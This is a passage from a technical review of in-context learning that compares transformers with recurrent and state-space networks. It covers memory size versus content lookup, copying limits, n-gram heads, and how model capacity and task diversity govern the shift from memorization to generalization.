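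Three smaller models, each with a billion parameters, isolate the effect of attention more clearly. One is a transformer, one is purely recurrent, and one is a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They trained on matched data with the same budget. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average loss, but their losses differed by type of token. On content words that did not complete a repeated phrase, the recurrent model beat the transformer, and the hybrid beat both. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token string, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the other two, which means it gave the correct token roughly 10% to 18% less probability.

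The hybrid thus kept the transformer's recall with only a quarter of its layers using attention. Park and colleagues had found the same on a small scale in 2024, when one hybrid block in an otherwise pure Mamba cut its retrieval error from 0.15 to 0.00006. A theorem in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. To solve one recall task, a pure state-space model needs a state that grows with the number of possible tokens, while a small hybrid can solve the same task.

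Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, found that the difference also depends on the length of the context. They trained several architectures on the same documents, with either softmax or linear attention. The two kinds of attention did equally well with contexts of 32 tokens, but softmax outperformed linear attention as the context grew to 8,192 tokens.

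Şahin and colleagues removed copying from a transformer's training signal and found that weaker recall does not necessarily mean weaker few-shot learning. The billion-parameter recurrent model could also do well on few-shot tasks. Testing Li and Merrill's three matched models on such tasks would be a good way to find out.

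## Memory size and content lookup as explanations of the architecture gap

Networks with a fixed-size state may learn in context less readily than transformers because their state is too small to hold the information from the examples. Or the state may be large enough, but the network has trouble finding the item in it that matches the query. If size is the problem, a larger state should help in any architecture. A better way of comparing the query with earlier items should help more if the problem is lookup.

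### Tasks made by random projection

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, provide the best evidence that state size matters. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and generated as many tasks from it as they wanted. For each task they drew a random matrix $A$ and a random permutation $\rho$ of the ten labels, then changed every image $x$ and its label $y$ to

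$$x' = Ax, \qquad y' = \rho(y).$$

Each value in the new image mixes all the original pixels, so a person would see only noise. But images that were alike stay roughly alike, so a learner can still classify them by comparison. A handwritten 3 might have the label 7 in one task and 0 in another. The network sees 100 images from a single task and predicts each label from the images and labels before it. It can memorize all the tasks if there are few, but when there are many it does better to learn each one from the examples.

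Kirsch and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of network size and number of tasks. Perceptrons that saw a single image and no examples could only memorize, and the number of tasks they could handle grew in proportion to their size. Transformers that saw examples could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including new ones, if they were above a certain size and trained on at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks.

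The transformers' behavior changed twice as the number of tasks grew. With few tasks, they were accurate from the first image and the examples didn't help. With more tasks, the examples did help, but only on training tasks, so the networks were using them to recognize the task, much as dMMSE picks a weight vector from its pool. With even more, the examples also helped on new tasks, even when the images showed clothes (Fashion-MNIST) instead of digits. Near this second change, at about 6,000 tasks, chance determined whether a run of a small transformer found the general solution or memorized, and almost no runs ended up in between.

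The next experiment compared architectures, all trained on tasks made from MNIST. The table gives each architecture's accuracy on the 100th image, after 99 examples. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Test images | LSTM | Transformer | VSML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 25.39% | 73.70% | 79.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 28.12% | 62.24% | 68.49% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 18.10% | 53.39% | 54.69% |
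| Ten random images with random labels | 58.72% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 12.11% | 19.40% | 24.09% |

The LSTM learned something from the examples, but far less than the transformer. Ordinary gradient descent on the same MNIST examples reached 70.31%, slightly below the transformer. VSML, an earlier design, consists of many small LSTMs that share one set of weights. It did best or joint best in every row of the table, so recurrence alone does not prevent a network from learning in context. Sharing weights also makes VSML treat all inputs and labels alike, which helps it with new tasks, so its large state may not be the only reason it did well.

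### State size and parameter count

To test the role of the state, Kirsch and colleagues changed the settings that affect it most in several architectures. State size was a better predictor of learning than parameter count. Architectures with the same state size learned about equally well, even though their parameter counts differed widely.

The two quantities grow in different ways. In a recurrent network, the state grows in proportion to the hidden size $N_H$. In a transformer, it grows with the product of the key size $N_K$, the number of layers $N_L$ and the sequence length $N_T$:

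$$N_S^{\text{recurrent}} \propto N_H, \qquad N_S^{\text{transformer}} \propto N_K\,N_L\,N_T.$$

The default transformer in these experiments had 4 layers and 8 heads, with keys and values of 32 numbers each. After 100 images it has stored $2 \times 4 \times 8 \times 32 \times 100 = 204{,}800$ numbers. The LSTM in the table had a hidden size of 256, so each layer carries 512 numbers from step to step, 256 each in its hidden state and cell state. To hold as many numbers as the transformer, a single LSTM layer would need 102,400 units and about 42 billion recurrent weights, because the number of these weights grows with the square of the hidden size.

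Some designs can enlarge the memory without a proportional increase in weights. One version of VSML in the comparison arranged small LSTMs of 64 units each in a square grid. Because the LSTMs share the same weights, going from one LSTM to a 24-by-24 grid raises the number of units from 64 to 36,864 without adding weights. Another design replaced the LSTM's cell state with a matrix, to which the network adds products of two vectors.

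These results favor state size over parameter count, but they don't separate the effect of storing more from the effect of reading the state better. The matrix LSTM reads its larger state by multiplying it with a query vector, a form of content lookup. A transformer with a larger state also has more keys to compare with the query. Kirsch and colleagues also report that LSTMs with more than 256 hidden units were harder to optimize, so the LSTM's low score partly reflects training difficulty.

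The random-image results in the table also cast doubt on memory size as the explanation. A network needs only to recognize ten images and store one of ten labels for each, about 33 bits of labels in total. The 512 numbers in the LSTM's memory seem ample for this, yet it was wrong on about four in ten images. It had trained on digits, not random images, so the test also measured how well its method transferred, but a lack of memory is unlikely to explain the errors.

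### How much memory the Omniglot test needs

In the Omniglot test, the networks read 17 tokens, made up of eight images, eight labels and the query. The larger transformer in Chan and colleagues' comparison had 12 layers of width 64. It stores a key and a value of 64 numbers for each token in each layer, and the matching LSTM keeps two vectors of 64 numbers per layer:

$$\text{transformer: } 2 \times 12 \times 64 \times 17 = 26{,}112, \qquad \text{LSTM: } 2 \times 12 \times 64 = 1{,}536.$$

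The transformer therefore has 17 times as much memory as the LSTM. But specifying eight labels out of 1,600 takes only $8\log_2 1600 \approx 85$ bits, and the LSTM's state has 49,152 bits, at 32 bits per number. Even if only one bit per number were usable, the state would have 18 times as many bits as the labels need.

The network must also store enough about the images to recognize a match. Describing each of the eight images with 64 numbers takes 512 numbers, a third of the LSTM's state. The LSTM could store less, since a bursty sequence contains only four different characters and the in-context test contains only two. Limited memory alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the LSTM fails this test.

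The MNIST tasks probably need much more memory than Omniglot. The LSTM received each image as 3,072 numbers, so storing one average image for each of the ten classes would take 30,720 numbers. A network could compress the images, but every task scrambles the pixels differently, so it can't learn in training which features to keep. Omniglot images are not scrambled, and an encoder can learn compact descriptions that also work for new characters. This difference may explain why state size predicted learning so well in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments but does not explain the Omniglot results.

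State size also poorly explains the results of Lee and colleagues' comparison of thirteen architectures. RetNet keeps a matrix of key-value products, which gives it a larger state than an LSTM of the same width, yet it almost always memorized on Omniglot. Lee and colleagues enlarged some networks to equalize parameter counts, so those runs don't test state size directly. The enlarged LSTM, with 4 layers of width 128, had a smaller state (1,024 numbers) than a 12-layer LSTM of width 64 (1,536 numbers).

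### Limits on copying

Memory size sets a hard limit when a network has to reproduce everything it has read. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) studied the simplest such task, in which a network reads a random string and then writes it out again. It compared transformers with networks that have a fixed-size state, including LSTMs and Mamba.

By the time a fixed-state network starts to write, its state determines everything it will produce. A network with $|S|$ possible states can therefore write at most $|S|$ different strings. There are $D^L$ equally likely strings of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ symbols, so

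$$\text{error} \geq 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

The network needs a state of at least $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits to copy at least half of the strings correctly, however many parameters it has and however long it trains.

A two-layer transformer can copy a string by looking up short runs of symbols, known as n-grams. It finds the last $n$ symbols it has written in the original string and writes the symbol that comes next. This is an induction head that matches several symbols instead of one. The method fails only if a run of $n$ symbols occurs twice in the original. In a random string of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of size $D$, the chance of this is below $L^2D^{-n}$. For 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, the bound is about 20% with $n = 4$ and 0.8% with $n = 5$. The width the transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, although its stored keys and values grow with the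 length itself.

For the same 300 letters, a fixed-state network needs about 1,409 bits, which fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each. The networks in the experiments had far more memory than that. Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model with about 160 million parameters each. Their LSTM had about 40 million, the most they could train successfully. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. The LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but never strings of that length, even when scored letter by letter.

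The memory bound can't explain these results, because both fixed-state networks had enough memory. Jelassi and colleagues make the same point about larger vocabularies. A state of 1,000 numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but a network may not learn to use its state that way.

Another experiment tested whether the transformer used n-gram lookup. Planting a duplicate run of up to four letters in a string hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy began to fall with duplicates of five letters, as expected if the network looks up runs of about five.

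In another of their tasks, the network has to find a given n-gram in a string and write what follows it. The order of the input made a large difference. When the n-gram came after the string, transformers trained on strings of up to 30 symbols still did well at 100, while the fixed-state networks did poorly beyond the training length. When the n-gram came first, the fixed-state networks generalized perfectly to longer strings, because they could keep the n-gram in their state and, as they read the string, store only what followed the match.

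Putting the query first did not help the LSTM in Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's rule task. Their LSTM could solve the training data by memorizing labels, whereas memorizing would not help with the random strings in Jelassi and colleagues' task. A lighter memory load may therefore make lookup easier without making a network learn lookup instead of memorizing.

Similar differences appear in language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text, but the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, at finding a phone number in a list of at least 70 names. Mamba also did worse at copying passages of ordinary text, although the larger models had enough bits in their state to hold them. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage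 harder to compress, hurt Mamba more than Pythia, so the limited size of the state seems to matter even when the passage could fit in it.

### The cost of finding the right item

A separate analysis by Arda and colleagues, from September 2026, distinguishes lookup from other uses of memory. It concerns a form of linear regression in which a label may arrive some time after the input it belongs to. Let $\rho(s)$ be the position of the input that goes with label $y_s$. The best possible prediction of the next label is

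$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = x_{\rho(t+1)} \cdot \hat{\theta}_t, \qquad \hat{\theta}_t = \sum_{s \leq t} K_{t,s}\, x_{\rho(s)}\, y_s,$$

where $\hat{\theta}_t$ is the current estimate of the regression weights and the matrices $K_{t,s}$ set how much each example counts. A network needs three operations to compute this:

- **Assembling evidence** means joining each label $y_s$ to its input $x_{\rho(s)}$.
- **Maintaining a belief** means combining these pairs into the estimate $\hat{\theta}_t$.
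- **Addressing** means finding $x_{\rho(t+1)}$, the earlier input that the next label belongs to.

State-space models are better at maintaining a belief, at least in the simplest case. When inputs and labels arrive together, the gradually fading weights of a single state-space layer work better than the equal weights of linear attention early in a sequence, when there are few examples. Over a long sequence, the attention layer's smallest possible regret is at least 15% higher than the state-space layer's.

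State-space models such as Mamba-2 can combine evidence with less memory than transformers when the delay is fixed and short, because a convolution retrieves the earlier input while the state maintains the estimate. Attention uses its stored context both to retrieve the input and to form the estimate, and that context must grow with the square root of the sequence length to achieve equally low regret. In the experiment with a 16-step delay, the smallest successful transformer stored 25,697 numbers, including its parameters, compared with 4,909 for the smallest successful Mamba-2.

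The advantage reverses when the network must look up inputs by content. Each input now carries one of $R$ keys, and the next key identifies the earlier input the network needs. The keys are randomly reordered every cycle, so a fixed delay can't find the match. Softmax attention needs a width proportional only to $\log R$, because many nearly perpendicular vectors fit into a few dimensions and the softmax magnifies small differences between scores.

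For example, a layer might have 32 keys of length 1 whose dot products with each other are at most 1/3. If the layer multiplies all dot products by 10, the matching key scores 10 and the others at most 3.33. After the softmax, each wrong key gets at most $e^{-6.67}$, or about 0.0013, of the matching key's weight, and the 31 wrong keys together get less than 4% of the total. Without the softmax, each wrong key could have up to a third of the matching key's weight, and together the 31 could outweigh it.

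A state-space model has to keep all the candidate inputs separate in its state, because any of them may be needed later. Arda and colleagues proved that a model with input-dependent gates in its first layer needs a width of at least about $R/\log R$, and they constructed one that succeeds with a width proportional to $R$. Softmax attention has an exponential advantage over such models. The regret of linear attention of any fixed depth keeps growing in proportion to the length of the sequence, whatever the width.

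They tested these predictions with two-layer LLaMA-type transformers and Mamba-2 models. The networks had to predict rewards, using keys to work out which earlier choice each reward belonged to. A network that ignores the history scores 0, and one that predicts as well as possible scores 1. The table shows the smallest tested width per layer at which a network scored at least 0.8. For Mamba-2, this width is the size of the recurrent state.

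| Number of keys | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 24 | none up to 16,384 |

The transformer's width hardly changed, while Mamba-2's quadrupled each time the number of keys doubled. Training difficulty may explain part of why Mamba-2's width grew faster than the theory requires. With 128 keys, its best score fell from 0.283 at width 8,192 to 0.186 at width 16,384. The wider model could have matched the narrower one by leaving half its state unused, so the drop must come from training. With a simpler kind of reward, Mamba-2 reached 0.8 with 128 keys at width 8,192.

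These widths also depended on an extra training stage, in which Arda and colleagues trained the networks to pair each reward with its earlier choice before training them to predict rewards. They reported the best of several runs. The results therefore indicate what each architecture can do when training goes well, not what it would usually learn without the extra stage.

The transformer's advantage is small at the scale of the Omniglot test. With eight keys, the transformer needed a width of 16 and Mamba-2 needed 64, and a bursty Omniglot sequence contains only four different characters. The proof also doesn't cover LSTMs, whose gates depend on the previous state as well as the input. The proof gives a good reason to expect recurrent networks to fall behind when there are many candidates, but not to expect them to fail when there are only four.

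Differences in lookup can also change how much a property of the data helps. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied regression in which the query resembles the inputs just before it, somewhat as a bursty sequence contains other drawings of the query's character. Both softmax and linear attention can solve this task. The resemblance reduced the error of every network they tested, but by much more with softmax attention. Resemblance among the examples alone raised the error, making a prompt about as useful as a shorter one with independent examples.

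### Building lookup into other architectures

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the lookup explanation more directly by adding lookup to networks that lacked it. It introduced RegBench, the set of random languages that Park and colleagues also used. Each language has 4 to 12 hidden states. In each state, one to four different symbols can come next, and the symbol chosen determines the next state. Each problem consists of 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the test languages don't appear in training.

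Akyürek and colleagues trained ten architectures on between 150 and 40,000 problems. Transformers did best at every amount of training data. Unless they had a great deal of data, most of the others did worse than a simple program that finds earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and counts what came next. The differences were smaller on associative recall. With 5,000 training examples, every architecture except S4 learned to retrieve the value paired with a key.

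RegBench is harder because a single symbol often isn't enough to identify the state. In an eight-layer transformer, two early layers each attended to the previous symbol, so each position collected information about the two symbols before it. A later layer attended to whatever had followed the same pair elsewhere in the problem. If the text ended in "nh", for instance, it attended to every symbol that had come after an earlier "nh". Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head.

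They then built such heads into RetNet and GLA, a form of linear attention with input-dependent gates. The added heads always attend equally to every exact match, so the network only has to learn how to use the matches, not how to find them. The table gives the accuracy after training on 2,500 problems. The unmodified transformer scored 92.6%.

| Added heads | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 52.6% |
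| Match the last symbol | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| Also match the last two | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Also match the last three | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Two of these heads closed nearly all of the gap, and three put both networks slightly ahead of the transformer. The transformer still predicted next-symbol probabilities slightly better. Since the original recurrent layers could use the retrieved information well, their main weakness seems to have been finding it.

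The experiment does not completely separate lookup from memory. An n-gram head must store which n-grams have occurred and what followed them, though it doesn't need to keep the whole input. The added heads therefore gave RetNet and GLA extra memory as well as a way to search it. Testing the same models with a larger state but no matching rule would have been a useful control.

Adding n-gram heads also improved language models with 340 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. The heads lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet and from 15.65 to 15.24 for GLA. The transformer improved most, from 16.96 to 15.82. The transformer trained on RegBench formed n-gram heads by itself, so this gain suggests that training on ordinary text doesn't fully develop them.

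### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network can represent a solution if some setting of its weights produces it, but training may not find that setting, or may find another solution first. The bounds on copying and addressing are limits on what a network can represent. They rule out networks that are too small, but don't show how often a large enough network will learn the solution.

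Recurrent networks rarely succeed on Omniglot, and training explains this more easily than a state that is too small. Runs with the same depth and width have the same state size, so if the state were too small, all of them would fail. At a P(bursty) of 0.9, Lee and colleagues' best LSTM learned to use the context and later went back to memorizing. Its state size was the same throughout, so the state was large enough for at least a partial in-context solution.

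Transformers can also succeed in some runs and fail in others. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, whether a transformer generalized depended on the random seed when the number of tasks was close to the transition. In Arda and colleagues' test with 128 keys, a transformer of width 24 succeeded with only one of three seeds, while one of width 64 succeeded with all three. Extra width can therefore make a solution easier to find, even when a narrower network can represent it.

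Kirsch and colleagues also found that the same transformer could memorize, generalize or learn almost nothing within 50,000 steps, depending on the number of tasks and the batch size. In one setting, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Larger batches shortened this plateau, and more tasks lengthened it. The plateau disappeared when part of each batch used the same label permutation. The network first memorized that permutation and then learned from examples. If the experimenters had stopped training early, they might have concluded that the transformer couldn't learn from examples, when it only needed more time or easier data.

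Recurrent networks may have similar difficulty learning lookup. Storing the pairs and matching a query to them are of little use separately, like the two parts of an induction head, so most runs on Omniglot may settle on memorizing before lookup develops, though an occasional run would still succeed. This doesn't fully explain RetNet, which learned lookup easily when the match was exact.

A larger state might still make training more likely to succeed by letting a network keep items further apart, which would make a half-learned lookup more useful and so easier to improve. If so, the share of successful runs should keep rising with state size well beyond the minimum needed for storage. No experiment has measured that share for recurrent networks on bursty data. Another experiment could start an LSTM from weights that already perform the lookup, then train it on fixed labels. If it kept using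 the context, the main obstacle would be finding the solution. If it drifted back to memorizing, as Lee and colleagues' best LSTM did, training on this data would favor memorizing even after the network had learned to look things up.

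## How model capacity changes the number of training tasks needed

Greater capacity can help or hinder in-context learning. A network that is too small may be unable to work out answers from the examples in its prompt, however diverse its training data. But a larger network can memorize more training tasks, so it may need a larger pool before it stops relying on memorized tasks. Experiments show both effects, and the clearest measurements come from regression with a finite pool of training tasks.

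### Measuring the threshold in regression

Raventós and colleagues locate the diversity threshold by training the same network on more data from the same pool. One copy trains for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, and another trains for as many steps with 512. They then measure how far each copy's predictions $\hat{y}_i$ on new tasks are from those of ridge regression:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_i^{\text{ridge}}\right)^2\right].$$

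Here $n = 16$ is the number of predictions in a sequence and $d = 8$ is the dimension. The pool is above the threshold if the extra data reduces $\Delta$. Even the smaller amount of data is 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 for each task in a pool of $2^{14}$. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

A network can begin to solve new tasks when the number of training tasks is well below the threshold. The 8-layer transformer already did better than dMMSE on new tasks when it was trained on somewhat more than $2^6$ tasks. With $2^{10}$ training tasks it was still less accurate than ridge regression, and with $2^{15}$ it matched ridge regression.

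A smaller transformer, with 4 layers and a width of 64, had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, about an eighth of the 8-layer transformer's. Training it four times as long did not change the threshold. Making it either wider or deeper raised the threshold, but making the 8-layer transformer wider had no visible effect. Raventós and colleagues conclude that capacity raises the threshold only up to a point.

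They also trained a 12-layer transformer with a width of 256, mainly for higher-dimensional problems. The table compares all three models on 8-dimensional regression. Its weight totals are based on about $12w^2$ weights per layer of width $w$ and exclude the input and output layers. A pool of $k$ tasks contains $8k$ numbers.

| Layers | Width | Weights | Approximate threshold | Weights per number in a pool at the threshold |
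|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.2 million | 2,900 tasks | 8.5 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.6 million | 23,000 tasks | 8.5 |
| 12 | 256 | 9.4 million | 16,000 tasks | 72 |

The 8-layer network has eight times as many weights as the 4-layer one, and its threshold was also about eight times as high, as one would expect if a network memorizes tasks until it reaches its capacity. But the experiments locate each threshold only to within about a factor of two, and the 12-layer network's threshold was no higher than the 8-layer network's, even though it has six times as many weights. The 12-layer network was trained with a lower learning rate, which may have affected the result, but the result agrees with the finding that extra width made no difference to the 8-layer network.

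Harder problems also raise the threshold. For the 12-layer network, it rose from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, lowered the threshold of the 8-layer network. But above the threshold, networks with more weight decay matched ridge less closely, so a lower threshold did not mean better predictions. The small transformer also had a lower threshold than the 8-layer network but was less accurate overall.

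### Running out of storage

The most obvious explanation for the threshold is limited storage:

1. To reach the lowest training loss, a network has to store every task in the pool.
2. A network of a given size can store only a limited number of tasks.
3. If the pool is larger than that, memorizing leaves some error.
4. Training can then reduce the error only by finding a method that works for tasks in general.

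He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, explain their results on modular arithmetic in this way.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, studied a network simple enough to show such a limit exactly. It is a single layer of linear attention trained on noise-free regression in $d$ dimensions. Only $d(d+1)$ of its weights affect the answer, and the prediction is $s \cdot \sigma$, where $\sigma$ lists those weights and $s$ depends only on the prompt. Training on $P$ prompts therefore means solving $P$ linear equations in $d(d+1)$ unknowns. Gradient descent follows

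$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = b - A\sigma, \qquad A = \frac{1}{P}SS^{\top} + \lambda I, \qquad b = \frac{1}{P}Sy,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the vectors $s$ for the training prompts, $y$ holds the correct answers and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. The weights settle at $A^{-1}b$.

With fewer prompts than unknowns, the network can fit its training data almost perfectly in ways that don't work for new tasks. With $d = 10$, there are 110 unknowns. After training on 10 prompts, the network had almost no training error, but its error on new tasks had risen. With 100 prompts, the error on new tasks fell throughout training. In a simpler version with $d^2$ unknowns and no weight decay, the network generalized only with more than $d^2$ prompts.

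Networks with a larger $d$ needed more tasks to generalize equally well. Capacity may not be the only reason, because $d$ also sets the dimension of the tasks, so the problem gets harder as the network grows. Each task in this model appears in only one prompt, so the network memorizes individual prompts, whereas the transformers in the larger regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues saw thousands of different prompts for every task.

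A transformer that runs short of storage might remember each task imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each weight vector in the dMMSE formula with a range of possible vectors around it, and chose the width of the range that gave the best results on new tasks. With pools of $2^{13}$ tasks or more, the transformer still did better than this formula. Imprecise memory of the old tasks therefore doesn't fully explain its success on new ones, though a lack of storage could still have led it to a different method.

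### A race between memorizing and matching

Reddy had suggested that memorizing and in-context learning develop independently and at different speeds. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, developed this idea into a theory that predicts the threshold.

The training set contains $K$ random vectors, each with a fixed label of $+1$ or $-1$. Each sequence contains $N = 100$ of these vectors with their labels, then repeats one vector as the query. Each vector shares a position with its label, so one attention layer is enough to find the query's earlier copy and read its label. The three-layer perceptron after the attention layer can memorize the labels. The trained network memorized the labels when $K$ was well below 10,000 and learned in context when $K$ was well above 10,000.

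For the theory, Nguyen and Reddy separated the two parts and added their outputs. The perceptron sees only the query $q$, and attention contributes

$$z = w\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot q}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot q}},$$

where $x_j$ is an item in the context and $\ell_j$ its label. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly attention favors items that match the query, and $w$ controls how much the retrieved label counts. Both start near zero. Early in training they change according to

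$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

$c_1$ is the average probability that the perceptron gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the perceptron memorizes. The other coefficient, $c_2$, lies between 0 and 1 and has little effect at first. A larger $w$ makes $\beta$ grow faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes $w$ grow faster, so in-context learning develops slowly at first and then rapidly. Because $c_1$ multiplies the growth rates of both $w$ and $\beta$, memorizing slows in-context learning by removing the errors that drive it. Attention has almost no influence on memorizing until in-context learning starts to develop rapidly.

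The total learning signal available to attention up to time $t$ is $I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$. If $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at $\beta_0$, in-context learning emerges when this total reaches

$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

If the perceptron memorized nothing, $c_1$ would stay at 1/2 and $I_K(t)$ would equal $t$. Therefore, $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is the time that in-context learning needs without competition from memorization. If the perceptron memorizes everything, the signal stops accumulating at some final value $I_K(\infty)$, and in-context learning emerges only if $t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K(\infty)$.

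Diversity matters because more items take longer to memorize. When Nguyen and Reddy trained perceptrons alone on 500 to 50,000 items, they found that $I_K(\infty)$ grew as $K^{\nu}$, with $\nu \approx 0.7$. Setting this equal to $t_{\text{ICL}}$ gives the threshold:

$$K^* \propto \left(N e^{-\beta_0}\right)^{1/\nu}, \quad \text{so} \quad K^* \propto N^{1.43}.$$

Doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. The measured exponent was 1.41 in the original transformer, which did not separate the two parts.

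The theory also explains why runs near the threshold usually either learn in context or memorize, with few in between. Suppose $N = 100$ and the accumulated learning signal levels off at $I_K(\infty) = 250$. A run that starts with $\beta_0 = 0.1$ needs a total of 227, so it learns in context. A run that starts with $\beta_0 = -0.1$ needs 277, so it memorizes instead. Few runs fall in between because the signal accumulates quickly at first and then slows, so a run usually reaches the required total early or not at all. About 250 runs with 9,666 items showed this split.

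Storage capacity could still set the threshold in another network. If a perceptron could never memorize all its items, $I_K(\infty)$ would be infinite and in-context learning would always emerge eventually. The perceptron in these experiments had not reached its storage limit even at 50,000 items, five times the threshold.

Nguyen and Reddy also raised the threshold sharply by making every sequence contain exactly 50 items with each label. In ordinary sequences, one label usually appears slightly more often, and the query is slightly more likely to have that label. This weak clue pushes $w$ in the right direction. Without it, many more runs failed to learn in context. Limited storage can't explain the higher threshold, since the network and the number of items to memorize were the same.

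### What each account predicts for a larger network

If storage sets the threshold, a larger network should need more tasks, and the threshold should keep rising for as long as the extra capacity lets the network store more. If the outcome depends on a race, the effect of size depends on which process it speeds up. Writing $I_K(\infty) = aK^{\nu}$ makes this explicit:

$$K^* = \left(\frac{t_{\text{ICL}}}{a}\right)^{1/\nu}.$$

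A network that memorizes twice as fast has half the value of $a$, which raises the threshold by a factor of 2.7. The threshold does not change if in-context learning also becomes twice as fast, and it falls if only in-context learning speeds up. Nguyen and Reddy did not vary the size of the perceptron, so these predictions extend their theory beyond what they tested.

A race between the two processes more easily explains why widening the 8-layer regression transformer had no effect. Beyond a certain size, extra width may speed up both processes equally or speed up neither. Measuring both speeds at each width would test this.

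The two accounts may also describe different thresholds. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ ten-state Markov chains. The network can identify which training chain produced a sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities. It can also count how often each state has followed the current one so far, which works for any chain.

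With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them without learning to count. To test whether this lower threshold depends on which process is faster, memorizing or learning to count, Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of each. Slowing part of the counting circuit's training, without changing what the network computes, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorizing, by giving the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold.

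There was also an upper threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network first learned to count and later switched to memorizing. The time between these events grew in proportion to $(7000-K)^{-2}$, so it was about 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Above 7,000, the network apparently keeps counting however long it trains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity in the circuit that identifies chains. The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct than for the lower one because it is extrapolated from finite training runs, but a count of the chains the network had memorized gave a similar figure.

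The regression threshold seems closer to the upper threshold, since it depends on whether further training moves the network towards memorizing. Below it, the small regression transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved away. Nguyen and Reddy measured whether in-context learning emerged at all, which corresponds to the lower threshold. Capacity could therefore matter in the regression experiments even though a race between memorization and in-context learning decided the outcome in Nguyen and Reddy's. This doesn't explain why widening the 8-layer transformer had no effect.

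Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor and a general one. A predictor gets more weight if it fits the training data better and less if it is more complex. The memorizing predictor fits the training tasks better, but its complexity grows with the number of tasks. With more training, its better fit can outweigh its complexity. The weighted average closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training. A larger network may learn complex predictors more easily. If so, it should memorize larger pools of tasks, as the small regression transformer did when it was made larger.

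### Depth in modular arithmetic

He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 and 6 layers on tasks of the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29.$$

Each pair $(a, b)$ defines a task, so there are 841 possible tasks. For example, when $a = b = 6$, the inputs $(1, 2)$ give $z = 18$. Each sequence contains up to 32 examples of one task, and the network has to predict $z$ without being given $a$ and $b$. All the networks had a width of 512.

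He et al. found the networks difficult to train. They chose tasks in groups of four that shared coefficients and gave every task an equal share of each batch. The networks did not learn without this balance. The number of tasks needed may therefore depend on how tasks are chosen and batched, as well as on depth.

At the end of training on 256 tasks, the 2-layer network failed on new tasks. The 4-layer network solved many of them when given enough examples, but still showed signs of memorizing. The 6-layer network had learned to solve new tasks earlier in training, but had mostly gone back to memorizing by the end. He et al. conclude that four layers gave the best balance.

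This ranking depends on when training stops. When each run was stopped at its best point, deeper networks did better on both training tasks and new ones. In some settings, the 4-layer network lost its ability to solve new tasks, but it kept that ability when trained on more tasks or on more of the possible inputs.

The 2-layer network did poorly because it relied on a limited method. It looked for an example whose inputs were a multiple of the query's. Given $(1, 2) \to 18$, it could answer the query $(3, 6)$ by multiplying by 3, which gives $54 \bmod 29 = 25$. It could not use the same example for $(3, 5)$. The 4-layer network learned to combine examples. If the context also contains $(0, 1) \to 6$, then

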